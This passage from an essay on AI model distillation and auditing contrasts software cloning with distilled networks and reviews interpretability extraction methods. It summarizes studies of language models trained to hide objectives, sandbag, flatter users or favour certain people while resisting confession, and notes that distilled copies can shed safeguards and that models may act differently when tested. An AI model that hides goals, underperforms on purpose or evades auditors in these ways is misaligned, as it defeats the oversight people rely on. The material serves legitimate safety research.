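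China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is legitimate in itself. They object that the companies had no permission, which is mainly a matter of contract. The American factual case is stronger than a bare denial, because Anthropic reported specific campaigns and OpenAI separately attributed a central part of another campaign to people linked to Moonshot. Chinese developers also have a plausible motive, since learning from somebody else's model saves computation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes them as having a large and growing deficit in computing power because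 of export controls.

### Abilities without safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that a distilled copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's statement that such copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" is a prediction rather than a measured result, but there are good reasons to expect it to be true.

Some safeguards are outside the model. OpenAI uses separate classifiers to check its models' inputs and outputs, and has investigators look for suspicious groups of accounts. A student model trained on the original model's answers can't learn these safeguards, just as a clone of a bank's software wouldn't include the bank's fraud department.

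Other safeguards are in the model, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A student trained on thousands of these refusals would learn to refuse too. But a developer collecting coding answers has no reason to ask for help with a weapon, and could easily delete any refusals that did turn up, since they are useless as coding examples. The student's training data would then contain no refusals.

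Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits that aren't visible in its training data, probably won't pass caution to a rival's model trained on another model's code. The effect depends on shared starting weights, and a rival's model has its own.

A student model can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data. OpenAI worries that a student trained on many harmless examples, such as finding and fixing flaws in one's own software, may learn skills that also work for attacking someone else's. A teacher that refused every harmful request could still teach the student most of what it needs for such attacks. The student's developer can add refusals afterward, but anyone with a copy of the weights can train them away.

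## Does reproducing a system's behavior show how it works?

A developer can use distillation to train a student that answers much as its teacher does and still not know how either network arrives at an answer. Compaq's programmer had never seen IBM's code, but he wrote the replacement himself and could explain what each part was for. How much people learn from copying a system depends largely on whether they have to describe its behavior in words or code.

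| | Cloning by people | Cloning by AI agents | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier observes | Traces, replies to probes, documents, sometimes disassembly | Documentation and the program's output, sometimes example tests | The teacher's answers, sometimes its probabilities or reasoning |
| What comes out | A specification, tests and readable code | Code, often in one or a few files, that perhaps nobody has read | Another network |
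| Who understands what | The developers understand the interface and their own code, but little of the original's inner workings | Possibly nobody, until someone reads the code | The developers know how they trained the student and how it scores, but not how either network works |
| How errors show | A program or a test fails, and a developer can trace the cause to a line | The output differs from the original's, and the cause is in the code for anyone who looks | The student gives a worse or different answer, with no line to trace it to |

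A clone written by an agent is ordinary source code, so a person can understand it with enough effort. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines, which someone reading 200 lines an hour could read in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A student network has no comparable code to read. If it makes a mistake, its developer can add examples and train it again, but this changes many weights at once and may change other answers too.

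### What Samba and Wine prove

Someone who wants to trust an AI model based on tests can cite Samba and Wine as precedents. Their developers worked without Microsoft's source code, yet many organizations have relied on Samba for their files, and Valve sells a console that depends on Wine.

These examples prove less than they seem to, because people who run a clone no longer rely on the original. A company that replaces a Windows server with Samba relies on Samba, whose code anyone can read. Samba's developers had to understand Windows well enough to write a replacement, but they didn't have to establish that Windows was safe, and their study didn't reveal the Zerologon vulnerability. Someone who audits a language model has a harder job, because the public will keep using the model that the auditor studied.

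The opposing argument is partly right. It holds that studying trained models from the outside must fail, because their inputs are open-ended and nobody specified what they should do.

Windows also accepts an astronomical number of request sequences, but nearly all its requests come from programs, which send the same ones every day on millions of machines, so a fault that affects many users soon shows up. People who talk to a language model, however, keep typing new sentences. Testing a random sample of recorded conversations can still put a limit on the rate of bad answers, as with any other system, but that limit doesn't apply when someone is searching for a weakness, and the tests can miss a rare phrase that triggers unusual behavior.

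Like a trained model, Windows had no complete specification, as Jeremy Allison found with oplocks. He could watch what happened with real Windows programs, so Windows in effect served as its own specification, and a distiller can use a teacher in the same way. The lack of a specification is a problem when judging whether the original behaves well, because no second system has the right answers. If a model tells a user that his business plan is excellent, somebody has to judge the plan before calling the answer flattery.

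Defenders of testing can rightly reply that the people who cloned Windows didn't understand its internals either, so a useful copy doesn't require inside knowledge. But Samba's developers did have an explicit account of the protocol and, by 2005, a test suite that covered most of it, according to Tridgell. Such an account, which a distiller lacks, lets a developer reason about cases nobody has tried, as Metzmacher did when he found Badlock.

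Even Samba's developers would have had little chance of finding a secret trigger in Microsoft's code by observing its behavior. Windows users have to rely on Microsoft's engineers, who can read the source code, to find one. The developers of a trained model have only its weights, which are much harder to interpret than source code.

### Extracting a state machine from a network

Several groups have tried to recover something like source code from a network, in a form that a person or a checking program can read. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. They trained the networks to accept or reject strings of symbols, then ran Angluin's L* algorithm with a trained network as the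 teacher.

Running the network shows whether it accepts a particular string. Checking a proposed state machine against it on every string is probably impossible in a reasonable time, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by looking at the carried numbers:

1. Divide the possible lists of numbers into a few regions, and treat each region as one state. This gives a second, rough state machine.
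2. Follow the rough machine and the one L* has proposed side by side until they disagree about a string.
3. Run the string through the network. If the machine from L* is wrong, the string is its counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, split one of its regions in two.
4. Repeat until the two machines agree or time runs out.

This uses the network's insides as well as its outputs. Someone learning the states of a distant web server has no such help.

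The method recovered the right machine for each of seven standard small languages, which need at most five states, in under two seconds each. In 54 trials with random languages, it recovered exactly the intended language 36 times within a 30-second limit.

The method also exposed networks that only looked correct. One, trained to recognize simple email addresses, was right on all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign, while random sampling found no new mistake in 400 seconds. By the earlier rule, 2,000 correct answers in a row limit the error rate to about 0.15 percent, but only for strings generated in the same way as the test set.

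The method failed on the same network. After about three minutes, L* produced a machine with 134 states whose answers on the training strings were close to random, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what this network had learned.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies L* to transformers, the design behind today's language models, to extract a type of state machine called a Moore machine. Checking a proposed machine against the whole network is still generally intractable.

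A full language model would be much harder for L* to learn, because L* has to try every possible next input from every state it finds. The log-in service had two inputs, but a language model may have 50,000 tokens, so even a four-state machine with that many inputs would need 200,000 rows in the table. A language model would also need vastly more than four states, because its next word can depend on almost anything earlier in the text.

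### Distilling a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled game-playing networks into such trees with a method called VIPER. It starts from games played by the network and then works in rounds:

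1. The current tree plays some games, and the program records the situations that come up.
2. The program looks up what the network would do in each situation.
3. It trains a new tree on all the examples so far, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong move would cost a lot.

In Atari Pong, a wrong move matters little when the ball is far away, but loses a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. When training gave more weight to the moments where a mistake matters more, a decision tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions together) played the game perfectly. An older method without this weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

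Bastani and colleagues also trained a 31-node tree for a simpler Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. It played perfectly in tests, but they wanted to prove that it could never lose. They reasoned that if every ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, it will keep returning forever. The proof therefore had to cover only 40 steps, from every starting position and speed within set limits. A tree applies a simple rule in each region of the game, so a standard solver could complete the proof in seconds.

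The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding a question at the top of the tree, and found that making the paddle slightly longer also worked. They proved that with either change, the tree never loses.

No number of test games could have given that guarantee, but it applies only to the tree. The original network didn't make the tree's mistake at the edge, so the tree didn't describe it exactly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the network had other faults. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network, much as a company that wants readable code for its file server has to run Samba.

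Trees also get larger as tasks get harder. The Atari tree worked from seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, whereas the network worked from the picture on the screen. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and reached 96 percent of the network's score. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's deep trees because people can't carry out the calculations themselves. That criticism is fair for the policy as a whole, since nobody could keep thousands of branches in mind, but it seems too strong for a single decision, which takes at most 16 questions in a tree 16 levels deep.

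### Programs inside transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports extracting short programs from transformers that were each trained on one artificial task. The programs are written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes extracting short, readable programs from a special transformer design called the Discrete Transformer.

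*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (October 2026) used networks whose restricted design lets researchers convert them into Python. One task was to label each number in a list with how often it appears, so that 5, 1, 5, 5 becomes 3, 1, 3, 3. A program for this task got every sampled test right, but the researchers also searched for counterexamples and found that programs with perfect test scores could still fail on other inputs. When they added training examples with larger counts, the retrained programs were right on every input in the range they checked.

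Random tests can easily miss cases where one number appears many times in a list. If a list has eight numbers, each chosen at random from 1 to 8, all eight will be the same in only about one list in two million.

Unlike language models, these programs are small enough to check completely. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* leaves open whether language models contain anything similar, though it describes separate small programs for separate tasks as plausible.

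The rules a trained model has learned may also not be worth reading. Other researchers trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board using a large collection of narrow rules, including one for when a player had just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied. A reader could follow each line of a program extracted from that network but might never recognize the rules of Othello in it.

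### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) cite the Othello result in arguing that networks with excellent outputs can be badly organized internally. Their main evidence comes from networks that generate a picture of a skull.

The network that draws the skull takes the position of one pixel and returns that pixel's color, so the finished picture shows its output for every possible input. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred it over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked from sets of 15. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it on the first network's output until the two pictures looked identical. This is distillation under nearly ideal conditions, because the student has the teacher's layout and is trained on its output for every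 pixel.

Each unit in these networks can also be drawn as a picture by coloring every dot according to how active the unit is there. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's pictures are patchworks that look little like a skull, and their left and right sides don't match until the last layer.

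The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, but in the trained network every change produced a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured," because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled," because unrelated things interfere with each other.

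*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two networks can be equivalent to an observer but respond differently when someone intervenes. For example, the two log-in services that count failures up from zero and down from three look identical from outside, but if a technician sets every stored number to zero, the first unlocks every account and the second locks them all.

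Developers often intervene on a distilled model by training it further. Two student models that give the same answers now might respond quite differently to the same training.

The skull example is enough to prove that networks with matching outputs can differ internally. It's much weaker evidence about large models, because the networks are tiny, each draws a single picture, and people had selected the bred one over generations for pictures they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues also chose which weight changes to display, though they published all of them.

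For language models, the evidence from Kumar and colleagues is mostly odd failures. GPT-3 added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three tries, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it didn't use one general method for adding. GPT-4 gets both right, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it has a general method or has only seen more examples. A network could use separate methods and still answer consistently, so their claim about the newest models needs evidence from inside the networks.

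### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested in 2025 how well people can find something hidden in a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, summarizes the design of their "auditing game":

1. One team, the red team, trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and such scorers have biases. The hidden objective was to exploit those biases.
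2. The red team also trained the model not to reveal the objective.
3. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, investigated the model with tests of its behavior, tools for looking inside it, and searches of its training data.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. With only four teams and one model, its failure could partly reflect who was on it. But the result makes sense, because training data can directly show what the red team taught the model, while someone who can only question the model has to guess which question would reveal it.

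*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest over sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The investigators didn't know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them, and the rules barred them from working out which original models the red team had started from. They could compare a suspect only with a weaker model they knew to be honest. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models because, as in the sealed-box problem, a model that gets 40 percent on purpose can give the same answers as one that can't do better.

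### Fifty-six models with secrets

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

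They taught each behavior in two ways. One was distillation, in which the model trained on conversations written by a version of Claude that was acting out the behavior. The other was training on 40,000 invented documents describing the behavior. They then trained every model to avoid confessing, using a milder and a stronger method, for 56 models in all.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most setups had one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Each figure below is an average over 16 runs on each of the 56 models.

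| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations from an automatic testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Answers after researchers pushed the model's internal numbers toward "honesty" | 22.3% |
| Answers whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Messages the model wrote when made to play the user, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
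| The model's continuations of plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The last three tools work from outside the model, and they did best. The tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the milder method against confessing. On those models, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone.

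In one case, a model trained to praise Anthropic's researchers behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, the users it wrote worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work at different companies and found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder training.

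These results are consistent with the auditing game, because the teams there relied on training data, which the agent didn't have. Together, the two studies suggest that seeing how developers trained a model currently helps an auditor more than seeing its internal numbers. The results don't show that testing from outside is reliable, because the best tool still failed 42 percent of the time with ten guesses allowed.

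Distilled behaviors were also harder to find than those taught through documents. On the distilled models with the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Deliberately planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, because narrow training leaves traces researchers can read.

The agent often used its tools badly. It never tried the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In another test, the model under investigation faked solutions to coding problems. A tool for reading its internal numbers pointed to programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same information, so the low scores for internal tools may improve.

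### Should auditors be limited to asking questions?

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that outside auditors generally get only black-box access to models before release. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue against this practice. They distinguish black-box access from white-box access, which includes the weights and the ability to train the model further, and from what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Their main objections to relying on questions alone are these:

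- There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the results.
- An auditor can't separate the model from the filters around it, and so can't tell which of them stopped a harmful answer.
- A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.
- A model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

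Casper and colleagues also write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is correct, and Moore proved it for sealed machines. But access to the weights doesn't yet provide such a guarantee for large models either. Casper and colleagues concede that thorough analysis at that scale is an open challenge.

They illustrate what inside access could add with a model that panders to its users' politics. A tester can ask many questions and find no pandering. Someone with access to the model's internal numbers could also check whether they encode if the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model can hardly tailor its answers to the user's politics, which would be much stronger evidence against pandering than a clean set of tests. But failing to find the information doesn't prove it's absent, and the skull network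 shows how scrambled the insides of a network can be.

The advantage of white-box access is clearer in attacks. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest toward a bad answer, while an outsider has to search for it. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

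*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it lets auditors examine systems of any design and repeat a query as often as they like. For example, an auditor can send a hiring program the same application a thousand times under different names, which would be difficult with a human recruiter. Black-box tests also examine the system itself rather than a description of it.

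That is a good argument for always including such tests, and Casper and colleagues don't dispute that they are useful. The two papers disagree less than the title of Casper's suggests, since the defense also discusses when an audit needs stronger access. But the defense goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. The model that praised Anthropic's staff behaved differently depending on who seemed to be asking, and a model that can recognize a test could also behave differently for an auditor.

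Developers understandably worry that auditors with full access might leak a model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers, or work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They also make a much easier request, that every audit state what access the auditors had. This matters because the team that failed in the auditing game could have truthfully reported that it had found no hidden objective.
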